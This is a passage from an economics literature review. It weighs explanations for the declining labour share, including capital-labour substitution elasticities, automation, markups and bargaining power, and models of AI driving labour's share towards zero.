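In an economy with output of 100, workers might receive 65 and capital 35, with 15 of the capital income needed to replace worn-out equipment. Capital's gross share is then 35 percent, and its net share is 20 ÷ 85, or 23.5 percent. With these shares, a gross elasticity of 1.25 corresponds to a net elasticity of only 0.84. Piketty's net elasticity of 1.3 to 1.6 would require a gross elasticity of about 1.9 to 2.4, far above even Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate. In a review excerpted in Bruegel's *The Piketty theory controversy*, Lawrence Summers said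 he knew of no study that put the net elasticity above one.

This is because each additional machine adds less to output than the last but wears out just as fast. If gross σ is 1.25 and saving raises this economy's capital-output ratio by 10 percent, capital's gross share rises from 35 to 35.7 percent, but its net share falls from 23.5 to 23.0 percent.

Rognlie's objection works against a theory based on saving, but much less against Karabarbounis and Neiman's, which is based on cheaper machines. Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2014) relays their reply that gross and net labour shares move in the same direction when new technology makes capital cheaper. When the price of a machine falls, so does the cost of replacing it, and depreciation remains the same fraction of capital income.

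Piketty's evidence has two other weaknesses. He and Zucman measured capital at market value, which rises when house or share prices rise even if nobody has built anything. Lawrence reports that Rognlie used book values instead and found that the average ratio of capital to income in these countries had fallen. Rognlie (2016) adds that outside housing, capital's share and the value of capital did not move in parallel.

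The saving rule is also doubtful. Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, object that it keeps net saving at a constant share of net income as growth slows. If that share is 12 percent and capital depreciates 6 percent a year, a fall in growth from 3 to 1.5 percent means gross saving has to rise from 29 to 41 percent of gross output to maintain the larger capital stock. People whose incomes are growing more slowly have no obvious reason to save so much more.

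### From factories to a national elasticity

Most studies put σ below one. Lawrence cites a 2008 survey in which Robert Chirinko favoured values between 0.4 and 0.6, and notes that 31 of its 36 estimates were below one. Many of these studies inferred σ from national trends, which is risky because technology and the prices of labour and capital change together.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, built up an estimate from American factories instead. They first compared factories in the same industry across local labour markets with different wages. In 1987, factories where wages were 10 percent higher spent about 6 percent less on capital for each dollar of pay, which implies a σ of 0.43 for the individual factory. High local wages could reflect unusual technology, so Oberfield and Raval also used wage differences from other sources, such as a pleasant climate,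 which lets employers pay less. Across years and methods, the estimates mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.5.

An economy can substitute capital for labour even if no factory does. When wages rise, factories that rely on machines gain a cost advantage and take customers from those that rely on workers. Oberfield and Raval combine the two effects in a weighted average:

industry σ = (1 − χ) × plant σ + χ × response of spending between plants

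χ measures how much factories differ in their use of capital. It would be zero if they were all alike and one if each used only capital or only labour. In 1987 it averaged about 0.1, and the response of spending averaged 2.9, so the industry elasticity was 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68. Adding shifts between industries gives an elasticity of 0.72 for manufacturing as a whole, which had fallen to 0.54 by 2007.

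With σ below one, cheaper capital relative to labour should have raised the labour share. Oberfield and Raval calculate that it raised the share in manufacturing by about 0.1 percentage points a year, both before and after 2000. Yet labour's share of manufacturing income, counting part of the income of the self-employed, fell from about 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in 2011. Other forces must have lowered it by about 20 points. Oberfield and Raval call this remainder the bias of technical change, but it also includes the effects of changes in markups, trade and consumer tastes. Even if σ were 2, the remainder would be 7 points.

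### Lawrence's estimates

Lawrence attributes the fall in the American labour share to labour-augmenting progress, but his evidence against capital deepening is stronger than his evidence for his own explanation. The capital stock of American manufacturing grew 4.3 percent a year from 1950 to 1980 but only 1.9 percent a year from 1980 to 2013. Between 1980 and 2012, manufacturing capital fell by a third relative to real output. Capital per worker rose, but largely because factories shed workers.

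To test his own explanation, Lawrence assumed that the efficiency of labour and of capital each grew at a constant rate. He then estimated σ in two ways, first by relating capital per worker to relative prices and then by relating relative prices to capital per worker. For the whole economy from 1980 to 2010, the average σ is 0.54 and the average predicted fall in the labour share is 6.7 log points, compared with an actual fall of 8.4.

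The estimates behind the average differ widely. The first method gives a σ of 0.19 and the second about 0.9. By Lawrence's formula, the first value implies that effective capital per unit of effective labour fell by about 5 log points over the 30 years, while the second implies a fall of about 86. The data are evidently not enough to determine how fast labour's efficiency grew, which is the central quantity in his explanation.

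Grossman and Oberfield make the theoretical point that purely labour-augmenting progress cannot change the labour share in the long run if investors supply as much capital as firms want at a constant return. A 10 percent rise in the efficiency of labour makes capital scarcer and raises its return, so investors add capital until it too has grown 10 percent. Under this condition, Lawrence's mechanism can lower the labour share only while investment lags behind.

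### Why the estimates differ

The table applies Karabarbounis and Neiman's equation to each estimate. The last column shows how a 25 percent fall in the cost of capital would change a labour share of 60 percent.

| Estimate | Comparison | σ | Change in labour share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Trends across countries, 1975–2012 | 1.25 | −2.5 |
| Autor and Kausik | United States over time, 1954–2019 | 0.92 | +0.8 |
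| Oberfield and Raval | American factories, 1972–2007 | 0.5–0.7 | +3 to +5 |
| Lawrence | United States over time, 1980–2010 | 0.54 | +4.6 |

Part of the gap between estimates comes from the unit of study, since a plant has fewer ways to substitute between capital and labour than an economy does. But moving from plants to the aggregate raised Oberfield and Raval's estimate of the elasticity of substitution only from about 0.4 to 0.7.

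The elasticity also depends on the time span, because factories take time to replace equipment. Oberfield and Raval followed the same plants over several years and found an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. Their main estimates already reflect long-run choices, because local wage differences last for decades. High wages may also encourage inventors to develop labour-saving machines, which in their model moves σ closer to one but never past it. Other long-run estimates conflict. Lawrence cites one study that found values above one and two that found values below one.

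Capital includes both equipment, which has become much cheaper, and buildings, whose prices have been fairly stable. *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* finds that the price of capital as a whole has changed little relative to output, so cheaper capital can explain less of the fall in the labour share. Joachim Hubmer found in 2020 that labour shares fell more in industries that used a lot of equipment relative to buildings, and concluded that σ is above one. Grossman and Oberfield reply that his conclusion depends on treating equipment and buildings as a single input. A warehouse robot may replace a packer, but both need a warehouse, so labour can be a substitute for one kind of capital and a complement to another.

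### Telling deepening from automation

A firm deepens its capital when it buys a second forklift for its drivers, and automates a task when it buys a forklift that needs no driver. Grossman and Oberfield criticise economists for calling both "automation", although a firm's choice to buy more machines itself needs explaining. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below one, a cheaper ordinary forklift raises the labour share, while a driverless one lowers it.

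Economists cannot separate automation from labour-augmenting progress using only national data on pay, prices and capital. In the constant-elasticity formula, automation raises the weight on capital, a. Suppose the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.6 and automation raises a ÷ (1 − a) by 10 percent. An economist who assumes that a is fixed would attribute the resulting change in income shares to a 15 percent rise in the efficiency of labour relative to capital. This could be why Alvarez-Cuadrado and colleagues needed an implausible annual fall in the efficiency of capital to match the American data.

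Lawrence's findings do not contradict the idea that robots are taking jobs, because robots taking jobs would produce much the same results in Lawrence's equations. Bunker, however, presents the findings as contradicting that idea in *Is technological change key in the decline of US labour's share*.

Records of which firms adopted which machines are more informative, and they show that labour shares generally fall after adoption. The capital stock in manufacturing is harder to reconcile with automation. If machines take over tasks and the return on capital stays the same, capital should grow relative to output, but in Lawrence's figures it fell. Returns in manufacturing rose to about 20 percent by 2012, which suggests that scarce capital, markups or offshoring also played a part.

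### Computers, software and data centres

Computing equipment and software have fallen in price more than any other capital goods, so they are a natural test of whether cheaper capital lowers the labour share. Grossman and Oberfield describe a 2021 study of French firms by Danial Lashkari and colleagues, who found that larger firms use more computing per unit of output. In their model, cheaper computing raised labour shares within firms but moved business to large firms with low labour shares. These effects offset each other, so cheaper computing did not reduce the national labour share between 1995 and 2007.

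The estimates of σ in the table use no data from after 2019, so they do not cover the recent boom in data centres for AI. Evidence from 2026 is indirect. Aldasoro and colleagues report capital deepening at European firms using AI, but this could raise or lower labour shares, because a faster computer on a clerk's desk and a server that does the clerk's job both appear in productivity statistics as more capital per worker.

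Data centres can also lower the national labour share without replacing any workers, because they employ few people for the value they produce. Suppose they grow from 1 to 3 percent of value added and pay 10 percent of it to workers, while the rest of the economy pays 60 percent. The national share falls by one percentage point. If depreciation is half of value added in data centres and 15 percent elsewhere, the labour share net of depreciation falls by only about 0.6 points, since much of the new capital income goes to replacing obsolete chips.

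## Weighing the explanations against each other

Published explanations for the fall in the labour share add up to three or four times the actual decline, according to Grossman and Oberfield's 2022 review. In Elsby and colleagues' American data, rising imports could account for 85 percent of the fall in the payroll share. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the worldwide fall to cheaper investment goods. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short attribute 59 percent of the American fall since 1980 to an ageing workforce, because older workers change jobs less often and so have less leverage over their pay. These three figures cover different places and periods, but they sum to 194 percent even without automation, markups and unions.

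Grossman and Oberfield give two reasons for the excess. Many of the supposed causes are parts of one process, and economists looking for the causes of a fall tend to neglect forces that raise the labour share. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons between industries, firms or regions, and Grossman and Oberfield share Richard Rogerson's objection to inferring national effects from these comparisons.

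### Why a gap between industries is not a national fall

A new technology changes how much labour firms want at current pay, and then it changes pay itself. Grossman and Oberfield express the combined effect in a formula equivalent to this one, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour:

change in ln(labour share ÷ capital share) = direct effect at current pay + (1 − σ) × change in ln(pay ÷ cost of capital)

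A comparison between industries captures only the direct effect, because the change in pay reaches all of them.

Suppose an economy has two industries of equal size, each with a labour share of 65 percent, and σ is 0.65. A new method makes labour 10 log points more efficient in one industry, where the direct effect is −0.35 × 10 = −3.5 log points. Investors then add capital until its return is back to its original level, by which time pay has risen about 5 log points in both industries. Customers keep spending equal amounts on the two products.

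| | Industry with the new method | Other industry | National labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Before pay rises | 64.2% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| After pay rises | 64.6% | 65.4% | 65.0% |

The gap between the industries stays at 0.8 points when pay rises. An economist who saw only that gap would infer that the national labour share had fallen by 0.4 points, but it ends up where it started.

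The example is extreme because the progress is purely labour-augmenting. With other kinds of technology, higher pay pushes the labour share up if σ is below one and down if σ is above one. If σ is below one, as many estimates suggest, comparisons between industries exaggerate the national fall.

Grossman and Oberfield argue that purely labour-augmenting progress could produce almost exactly the effect that Autor and Salomons found in industries with rising total factor productivity (TFP). They compare a predicted −0.54 with an estimated −0.58, but the prediction is for the ratio of labour's share to capital's after 1 log point of TFP growth, while the estimate is for labour's share alone after 2.58 log points. When both are expressed as the effect on labour's share per log point of TFP growth, the prediction is −0.19 and the estimate is −0.22, so their argument still holds. The industry result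 is equally compatible with automation and with no lasting change in the national labour share, although the national share did fall.

### Causes that overlap and causes that offset each other

Cheaper computing can lead large firms to automate, which helps them take customers from smaller rivals and raise their markups. If this lowers the labour share by 3 points, a study of automation and a study of market power may each find an effect of 3 points, and a reader who adds them gets 6. Grossman and Oberfield use a similar example. In the longer review, they also describe how better communications make offshoring cheaper and may weaken unions, so separate studies of trade and unions can count the same change twice. They therefore doubt that technology and market power are rival explanations.

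A total above 100 percent can also be correct. If some forces lowered the labour share by 9 points and others raised it by 3, the downward forces account for 150 percent of the net fall of 6 points. Studies that estimate several causes at once handle this better if their estimates must sum to the actual change.

### Separating four causes by their side effects

Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2022), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, estimated the effects of four causes together, using American quarterly data for 1983 to 2018. They used a growth model to work out how each cause should change output, hourly pay, hours and profits four years later. They then used these patterns to match lasting changes in the data to causes, without restricting how the labour share should respond. The table lists the patterns for changes that raise output, so the markup row describes a fall in markups.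 A rise in markups would reverse the signs in that row.

| Cause | Output | Hourly pay | Hours | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker bargaining power of workers | Up | Down | Up | Unrestricted |
| More automation | Up | Down | Down | Unrestricted |
| Lower markups | Up | Up | Unrestricted | Down |
| Better or cheaper investment goods | Up | Up | Unrestricted | Up |

Automation accounts for over 80 percent of the unexpected movements in the labour share in the short run and at least half over ten years. Markups account for most of the rest over ten years. These percentages cover rises as well as falls, so they don't mean that automation caused half of the decline. Bergholt and colleagues also reconstructed the decline itself and found that automation mattered increasingly from the early 2000s and markups especially after 2009.

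Better investment goods raised the labour share slightly, which implies that σ is below one. As a check, Bergholt and colleagues constrained the model so that capital and labour were easy substitutes. Investment goods still explained little, while the contribution of markups at the ten-year horizon rose to about half.

The large role that Bergholt and colleagues find for automation depends on how their method identifies it, which is by a rise in output alongside a fall in pay and hours. They acknowledge that offshoring could produce the same pattern. In the task model, automation that cuts costs a great deal can raise average pay, and the method would then classify it as something else, so what it labels automation is closer to the "so-so" kind. Automation in their estimates also has no visible effect on investment, which is odd if firms were buying machines to replace workers.

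### Different causes in America and Europe

*Understanding the Transatlantic Divide in Labor Income Shares* (Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to annual data for 1960 to 2023. It compares the United States with the common trend in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, using a labour share that covers the whole economy and includes estimated pay for the self-employed. Its category of labour-saving technology includes automation and globalisation, and its labour market factors include bargaining power and the supply of workers. The table gives changes in the labour share in percent, not percentage points.

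| | US, 1981–2000 | US, 2001–22 | Europe, 1981–2000 | Europe, 2001–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-saving technology | −1.19 | −6.47 | −2.75 | +1.77 |
| Labour market factors | −0.36 | +1.18 | −7.27 | −2.36 |
| Markups | −0.04 | −0.65 | −1.10 | +1.15 |
| Other technology | +1.65 | +1.09 | +0.90 | +0.12 |
| Total change | +0.05 | −4.85 | −10.22 | +0.68 |

Labour-saving technology accounts for 133 percent of the fall in the American labour share after 2000. The figure exceeds 100 percent because other forces offset part of technology's effect. If the labour share started at 60 percent, the total fall would be 2.9 percentage points. Removing intellectual property from investment or using the payroll share barely changes the American result, with labour-saving technology contributing −6.7 to −6.8 percent.

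The European result is less secure. In the main estimates, labour market factors contribute most to the fall between 1981 and 2000. A further breakdown puts the contribution of weaker bargaining power at 4.2 percent and that of a larger supply of workers at 3.1 percent. But when Bergholt and colleagues leave out Spain, labour-saving technology becomes the larger cause, at −3.8 percent against −2.9 percent for labour market factors.

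To separate automation from globalisation in the United States, one study divided automation's share of patents by imports' share of GDP. It assumed that automation raises this ratio and globalisation lowers it. On that basis, automation lowered the labour share by 5.0 percent between 2001 and 2014, markups by 0.9 percent and globalisation by 0.7 percent. But the ratio fell until about 2000 and then began to rise, so the test was likely to favour automation in the same years that the labour share dropped.

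The small role for globalisation conflicts with Elsby and colleagues' finding on imports. Grossman and Oberfield also report that Autor, Dorn and colleagues found no larger falls in the labour share in manufacturing industries with more exposure to Chinese imports, which further weakens the import explanation.

### Firm records from five countries

Studies of a single cause may exaggerate its importance because they leave out the others. If so, the estimates should shrink when economists include all the causes together. Harrison (2024), in *Disentangling Various Explanations for the Declining Labor Share*, tested this with records from France, Germany, Hungary, Sweden and South Korea for 1995 to 2019. About 10 million annual records included the value added needed to calculate a labour share. She measured technology by research spending, globalisation by exports, and market power by the sales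 of the four largest firms in a sector. She also included intangible assets such as patents and software.

The estimates for whole sectors barely shrink when the other causes are included. With or without them, the labour share is 1.0 to 1.1 percentage points lower where research spending is 1 point higher as a share of revenue. A 10-point rise in the four largest firms' share of sales goes with a fall of about 1.6 points in the labour share, and a 10-point rise in exports' share of revenue goes with a fall of 1.7 to 2.0 points.

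Harrison concludes that earlier studies did not seriously overstate the effect of each cause by examining causes one at a time. That answers the objection that those studies omitted other causes, but her comparisons still leave out how pay across the economy might respond.

Harrison ranks research and exports above market power, but the ranking compares the effects of equal changes in each measure. Firms spend only a small part of their revenue on research, so a rise of a full percentage point is large. Ranking the causes by what they did to labour shares would require multiplying each estimate by how much its cause changed. When she looked at five-year changes in each sector, only exports kept a statistically clear link with the labour share.

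The effects also differ in direction between countries. Labour shares rise with market concentration in Sweden, where unions represented 65 percent of workers in 2019, and fall with it in the other four countries. Harrison argues that strong unions can win workers part of the extra profit, but one heavily unionised country is weak evidence for this. Research spending is associated with lower labour shares in Sweden but higher ones in France and Germany, which is hard to reconcile with a single effect of technology. Harrison left out the United States because she had too few American firms.

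### Automation and the division of profits

Two models of the American economy give a larger role to the division of profits between workers and owners. *A decomposition of the labor share decline in the US business sector* (Bazot and Guerreiro, 2025) divides the fall over the past three decades into four parts: the displacement of workers from tasks, workers' rents, capital owners' rents, and the substitution of capital for labour. Rents are income above what workers or capital could earn elsewhere. The main causes in their model are task displacement and a shift of rents from workers to owners, while substitution has no lasting effect.

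*Back to the Surplus* (Jacobo, 2022) compares the effects of automation with those of labour institutions such as unions, minimum wages and unemployment benefits. In the model, automation can explain much of the fall in the labour share after 2000. But it also raises unemployment, whereas actual unemployment fell after the early 1980s and profitability rose. Weaker institutional support for workers explains both of those trends but not the changes in capital relative to output, so the model needs both automation and weaker institutions. Jacobo leaves out market power, partly because its effects are hard to distinguish from those of weaker bargaining power. The model therefore cannot show whether owners gained because unions weakened or because firms faced less competition.

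### How far the methods agree

Most studies of the United States find that capital deepening alone did not cause the fall. Bergholt and colleagues reach this result from national data, Bazot and Guerreiro from a calibrated model, and Oberfield and Raval from factory records. Karabarbounis and Neiman's comparison of countries is the main evidence against this conclusion. Cheaper machines could still be the original cause if they lead firms to automate, as in Hubmer and Restrepo's model. Studies that attribute the fall to automation would then be describing a later stage of the same process.

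Labour-saving technology is the strongest candidate for the American fall since 2000. National data point to it, and firms' labour shares generally fall after they adopt robots, which is evidence of a quite different kind. There are three main objections:

- European firms could buy much the same machines, yet labour-saving technology did not lower Europe's labour share after 2000 in the 2026 estimates.
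- American productivity growth was faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when the labour share was higher. Grossman and Oberfield reply that a single advance in information technology can lead to slower productivity growth later, so the slowdown doesn't rule technology out.
- The national estimates may count offshoring or other forces as technology.

Bergholt and colleagues' estimate of the role of bargaining power in the United States depends heavily on their assumption that firms hire more when workers' bargaining power weakens. But where employers have power over wages, a cut in the minimum wage can reduce hours and output. They would then mistake weaker bargaining power for a change in investment goods. Bazot and Guerreiro and Jacobo do not rely on this way of classifying causes, and they find that a shift of income from workers to owners mattered a great deal. The small American estimate for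 labour market factors is therefore weak evidence that the decline of unions did not matter.

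## Models of a temporary or a lasting fall

Even if labour-saving technology caused much of the fall in the American labour share since 2000, the share could recover while firms keep using that technology. A technology shock has a transitory effect if the labour share falls and later returns to its earlier level without an opposite shock, and a permanent effect if the share settles at a lower level. Both terms describe the response to a single shock, so how long the share stays low also depends on whether more shocks follow.

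The table shows three paths for a labour share that starts at 60 percent. Each shock lowers the share by 3 percentage points, and a transitory loss halves every ten years.

| | One shock, transitory effect | One shock, permanent effect | A new shock every ten years, each with a transitory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the first shock | 57.0% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Ten years later | 58.5% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
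| Twenty years later | 59.3% | 57.0% | 54.8% |
| Thirty years later | 59.6% | 57.0% | 54.4% |
| Eventually | 60.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |

The share ends up lowest with repeated shocks, although the effect of each one fades. A decline that lasts for decades therefore does not prove that the effect is permanent. If the shocks stopped, the share would rise back to 60 percent.

### Research that shifts towards capital

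The labour share can recover if inventors respond to how income is divided. In the model in *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2003), technology shocks and policy changes move the share for a time, but it tends to return to a constant long-run level.

Scientists in the model invent either goods made with labour or goods made with capital. If there are n labour-made goods, each accounts for total pay divided by n, and its inventor's profit is proportional to that amount. Research also builds on earlier work in the same field, so a scientist's output of new labour-made goods is proportional to n. The two effects cancel:

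return to research on labour-made goods ∝ n × (total pay ÷ n) = total pay

By the same reasoning, the return to research on goods made with capital is proportional to total capital income. When a shock raises capital's share, scientists therefore move towards capital-augmenting research, which makes capital more effective. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below one, this lowers capital's share, and the shift continues until income is divided as before.

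Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is 0.6 and a shock cuts the labour share from 65 to 62 percent. The share returns to 65 percent once effective capital has grown 21 percent relative to effective labour. If σ were 1.25, the same growth would lower the share further, to 61.1 percent, and make capital-augmenting research even more profitable.

In Acemoglu's equations, the long-run labour share depends on how productive research is in each field, not on the weight of capital in production. An invention that permanently raised this weight would therefore change the labour share only temporarily. A tax on capital income also leaves the long-run share unchanged, because firms invest less but scientists make capital more productive.

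The recovery depends on three conditions:

- **Capital and labour must be hard to substitute (σ below one).** Most estimates meet this condition. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25 does not, but Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2021), in *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares*, argue that leaving out rising education biases such estimates upwards.
- **Research must build mainly on earlier work in its own field.** If each discovery helped both fields equally, the model would have no path with steady growth and stable income shares. Patents do tend to cite others from the same industry, but the data do not show whether an invention augments labour or capital.
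- **Old inventions must become obsolete.** Scientists then have to work in both fields just to replace what is lost, and they do so only when income is divided in one particular way. Without obsolescence, the economy can settle at many different labour shares, and a fall from one to another need not reverse.

Even with these conditions, Acemoglu's proof that the economy returns to balance from any starting point covers only the special case where households do not mind uneven consumption. In other cases, he proves a return only for economies that start close to balance.

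Grossman and colleagues also object that the model has no net capital-augmenting progress in the long run, but capital goods of a given quality have been getting cheaper for a very long time. The mechanism could still operate, but the economy seems never to have reached the balance the mechanism is supposed to restore.

### Cheap labour and new tasks

In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) apply a similar idea to the task model. Researchers can either automate existing tasks or create new ones in which people have the advantage. Automation makes labour cheaper, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to create tasks for people.

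If a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine can do the same work for $27, automating the task saves $3 an hour. If earlier automation has pushed pay down to $28, the saving is only $1. The lower pay also makes a new task that needs people $2 an hour cheaper, so more research goes into creating such tasks. In the model, new tasks replace the oldest ones, which machines do. If people did 60 of 100 tasks and have lost 3 to machines, three new tasks bring the labour share back from 57 to 60 percent.

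This correction fails if machines are cheap enough. If a machine costs $5 an hour, a fall in pay from $30 to $28 only reduces the saving from automation from $25 to $23, so firms still have a strong incentive to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that if the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to wages, firms eventually automate every task.

Whether the labour share recovers also depends on what caused the burst of automation. The share returns to its old level if researchers happened to make several automation breakthroughs in a row, but if automation has become permanently easier to invent than new tasks, the same forces stop the fall without reversing it. In a policy brief from the same year, Acemoglu and Restrepo write that the economy then settles at a lower labour share and perhaps lower employment. They add that inequality may stay higher even if the share recovers, because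 new tasks may favour some workers over others.

Their estimates for the United States show displacement speeding up and reinstatement slowing after 1987, with little sign of a correction so far. If falling labour costs were steering research towards new tasks, other forces outweighed that effect for thirty years.

### Machines that firms cannot quickly change

Slow investment can also make an effect on the labour share temporary. An owner who has built a factory for 100 workers cannot easily run it with 80, but can design the next one differently. Caballero and Hammour (1998), in *Jobless growth*, use this to explain why the labour share in France rose and then fell. Employees' pay was about 67 percent of business value added around 1970, peaked at about 72 percent and later dropped to 62 percent.

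In their model, stronger job protection, higher unemployment benefits and higher payroll taxes cause a shock by raising workers' claims. At first, firms are stuck with their existing plants, so workers gain at the owners' expense. Firms then hire less and build plants that need fewer workers, until new investment earns its normal return.

| Long-run outcome | Before the shock | After, with plant design fixed | After, with plant design free to change |
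|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 69.2% | 71.2% | 63.9% |
| Unemployment | 2.7% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Capital ÷ annual output | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.85 |

In this case the labour share rises only temporarily, and the return on capital recovers. The labour share ends up about 5 points below where it started, even though workers keep their new rights. A reversal in the labour share is therefore not evidence that the cause of the earlier change has gone away.

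In Acemoglu's alternative account of the same events, a rise in the minimum wage relative to income lifts the labour share at first. Research then shifts, and the share returns exactly to its old level with fewer people in work. The French share fell well below its old level, which fits Caballero and Hammour's account better.

Caballero and Hammour's result requires investors to supply plenty of capital at the going return and firms to replace labour easily in new plants. If capital is scarcer, workers keep part of their gain. The second requirement is more doubtful. The simulation sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, at 6 for new plants, but ordinary estimates from the French data range from about zero to 0.75. Caballero and Hammour get values between 2.4 and 6.5 only by estimating how much capital new plants use, with a method they call very crude.

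Applied in reverse, the model implies that labour's share might recover after workers lose bargaining power. Owners would gain at first, but firms would later build plants that use more labour. This shift would help much less after automation, because firms would have no reason to build new plants without robots.

### Falls that settle and falls that continue

In the simplest case of a permanent fall, new tasks do not offset a single burst of automation, so the labour share drops once and stays at the lower level.

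If automation keeps outpacing new tasks, the labour share keeps falling. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a net loss of 0.35 percent a year for the United States after 1987. With no other changes, a loss at that rate would lower a labour share of 60 percent to 54 percent after 30 years and to 42 percent after a century.

Automation can also continue without changing the labour share if machines improve fast enough at the tasks they already do, because such improvement raises the share when tasks are complements. *Understanding Growth Through Automation* (2022) identifies the only task technology that allows steady automation with a constant labour share, and shows that it gives a Cobb-Douglas production function for the whole economy. Because no other technology allows this balance, the share would stay stable only if the gain from better machines exactly offset the loss from automating more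 tasks.

Ray and Mookherjee, in *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor*, show that labour's share of income can fall to zero without any technology shock. People can add to their capital without limit, but they cannot copy themselves. As capital accumulates, firms automate more tasks, and capital income grows faster than pay, although real wages could also rise indefinitely.

### Slower productivity growth

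Grossman and colleagues attribute the fall to slower technical progress. In their model, the long-run labour share depends on how fast technology improves and not on how advanced it is. The link runs through education:

1. Slower growth lowers interest rates. If households strongly prefer steady consumption, interest rates fall by more than wage growth.
2. Schooling costs pay now and brings higher pay later. Lower interest rates make that later pay more valuable, so people study longer than they otherwise would at the same level of technology.
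3. Skilled workers make better use of machines. More schooling therefore has the same effect on income shares as a reduction in capital per worker.
4. If σ is below one, scarcer capital earns a larger share of income, and the labour share falls.

Suppose wage growth slows from 2 to 1 percent a year and the interest rate falls from 5 to 3 percent. The gap between the two rates narrows from 3 to 2 percentage points. A pay rise that lasts indefinitely is then worth 50 times its first-year value, up from 33 times.

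In the model, better and cheaper machines raise the labour share, and rising education lowers it. These effects balance when growth is steady. A lasting slowdown in growth changes the balance, and the share settles at a lower level. It would recover only if growth sped up again, so the fall is permanent by the definition used here.

*The productivity slowdown and labor's income share*, a VoxEU summary by the same economists, estimates that when growth in output per hour slows by one percentage point a year, the labour share falls by 4.6 points if the cause is slower labour-augmenting progress and by 5.9 points if it is slower capital-augmenting progress. The summary attributes between half and all of an American fall of five or six points to the slowdown. But some versions of the model give a fall of only 1.5 points, less than a third of the American fall.

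The timing does not fit this explanation well, because the summary dates the slowdown to the 1970s but the American labour share fell most steeply after 2000. New graduates take decades to replace older workers, which could account for some of the delay. The model also produces the slower rise in education levels among Americans born after about 1950 only if capital-augmenting progress slowed. But Karabarbounis and Neiman found that investment goods became cheaper faster after 1980, which suggests that this progress sped up.

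Autor and Salomons found that labour shares fall in industries where total factor productivity (TFP) grows faster, but in this model faster TFP growth raises the national share. Both can be true, because interest rates and the value of schooling change for the whole country at once, and a comparison between industries removes such changes.

For example, suppose two industries both start with a labour share of 60 percent, and over some years TFP grows by 20 log points more in one than in the other. Autor and Salomons's estimate implies that the labour share in the industry with faster TFP growth falls by about 2.6 points relative to the other's. Over the same period, growth slows nationally, and longer schooling lowers the labour share in both industries by 4.6 points.

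| | Faster-growing industry | Slower-growing industry |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share at the start | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Effect of its own extra TFP growth (points) | −2.6 | 0 |
| Effect of the national slowdown (points) | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| Labour share at the end | 52.8% | 55.4% |

Autor and Salomons estimated how the labour share responds within five years to a one-off rise in the level of TFP, while Grossman and colleagues model a lasting change in its growth rate. The industry evidence therefore neither supports nor contradicts the explanation by Grossman and colleagues.

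### When machines can do the new tasks too

A lasting acceleration of growth would raise the labour share in Grossman and colleagues' model. The labour share falls instead in most models of advanced AI, because AI may change which tasks need people.

Drozd and Tavares (2024), in *Generative AI*, argue that AI will mainly automate tasks that people do, and will do less to improve the work machines already do. Such improvements helped offset the effect of earlier automation on the labour share, so they conclude that AI could lower the share permanently, even with full employment. Workers could still be better off if AI were far more productive than the people it replaced. The argument is strongest for the years when AI is taking over new tasks. After that, later versions will do the same tasks better or more cheaply, which would tend to raise the labour share if people still did other necessary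 work.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy where no necessary work is left for people alone. It rests on two premises: computers can do any kind of work for a finite amount of computing power, and total computing power grows without limit. The paper divides work into two kinds:

- Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Otherwise, it becomes ever more expensive.
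- Supplementary work, perhaps including arts and hospitality, can stay the same size without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive.

Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work, though some people may still do it alongside machines. Output then becomes roughly a sum:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace human workers)

Here A is the output from one unit of computing power. People still earn wages, because using a worker saves computing power that has other uses. On average they earn more than before. But a worker's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, so wages stop growing with the economy and the labour share tends to zero.

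The self-correction in *The Race between Man and Machine* no longer works in this economy, because people have no lasting advantage in new tasks, even though cheap labour may still encourage their creation. Acemoglu's research mechanism fails too, because computing power and people are perfect substitutes in the sum above. This puts σ far above one, so more effective capital lowers the labour share.

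Restrepo's formula also caps the labour share at the human part of the sum divided by the total. The table shows this cap for 10 billion workers at the low and high ends of Restrepo's range for one person's computing power, in operations per second.

| Total computing power (operations per second) | Limit if one person equals 10^15 | Limit if one person equals 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 (about today's level) | 99.99% | almost 100% |
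| 10^25 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10^28 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10^30 | 0.001% | 1% |

With today's computing power, the limit would hardly matter even if AI could do everything. By Restrepo's figures, total computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2025. At that pace, the limit would reach 50 percent in roughly 25 to 40 years. This estimate is rough, because an AI system may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

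The result would change if limits on energy or materials stopped computing power from growing, because the labour share could then settle above zero. It would also change if people refused to use machines for some kinds of work at any price. Restrepo doubts that they would, and argues that enough computing power could make up for the missing "human touch", for instance by giving a patient a tireless team of expert therapists.

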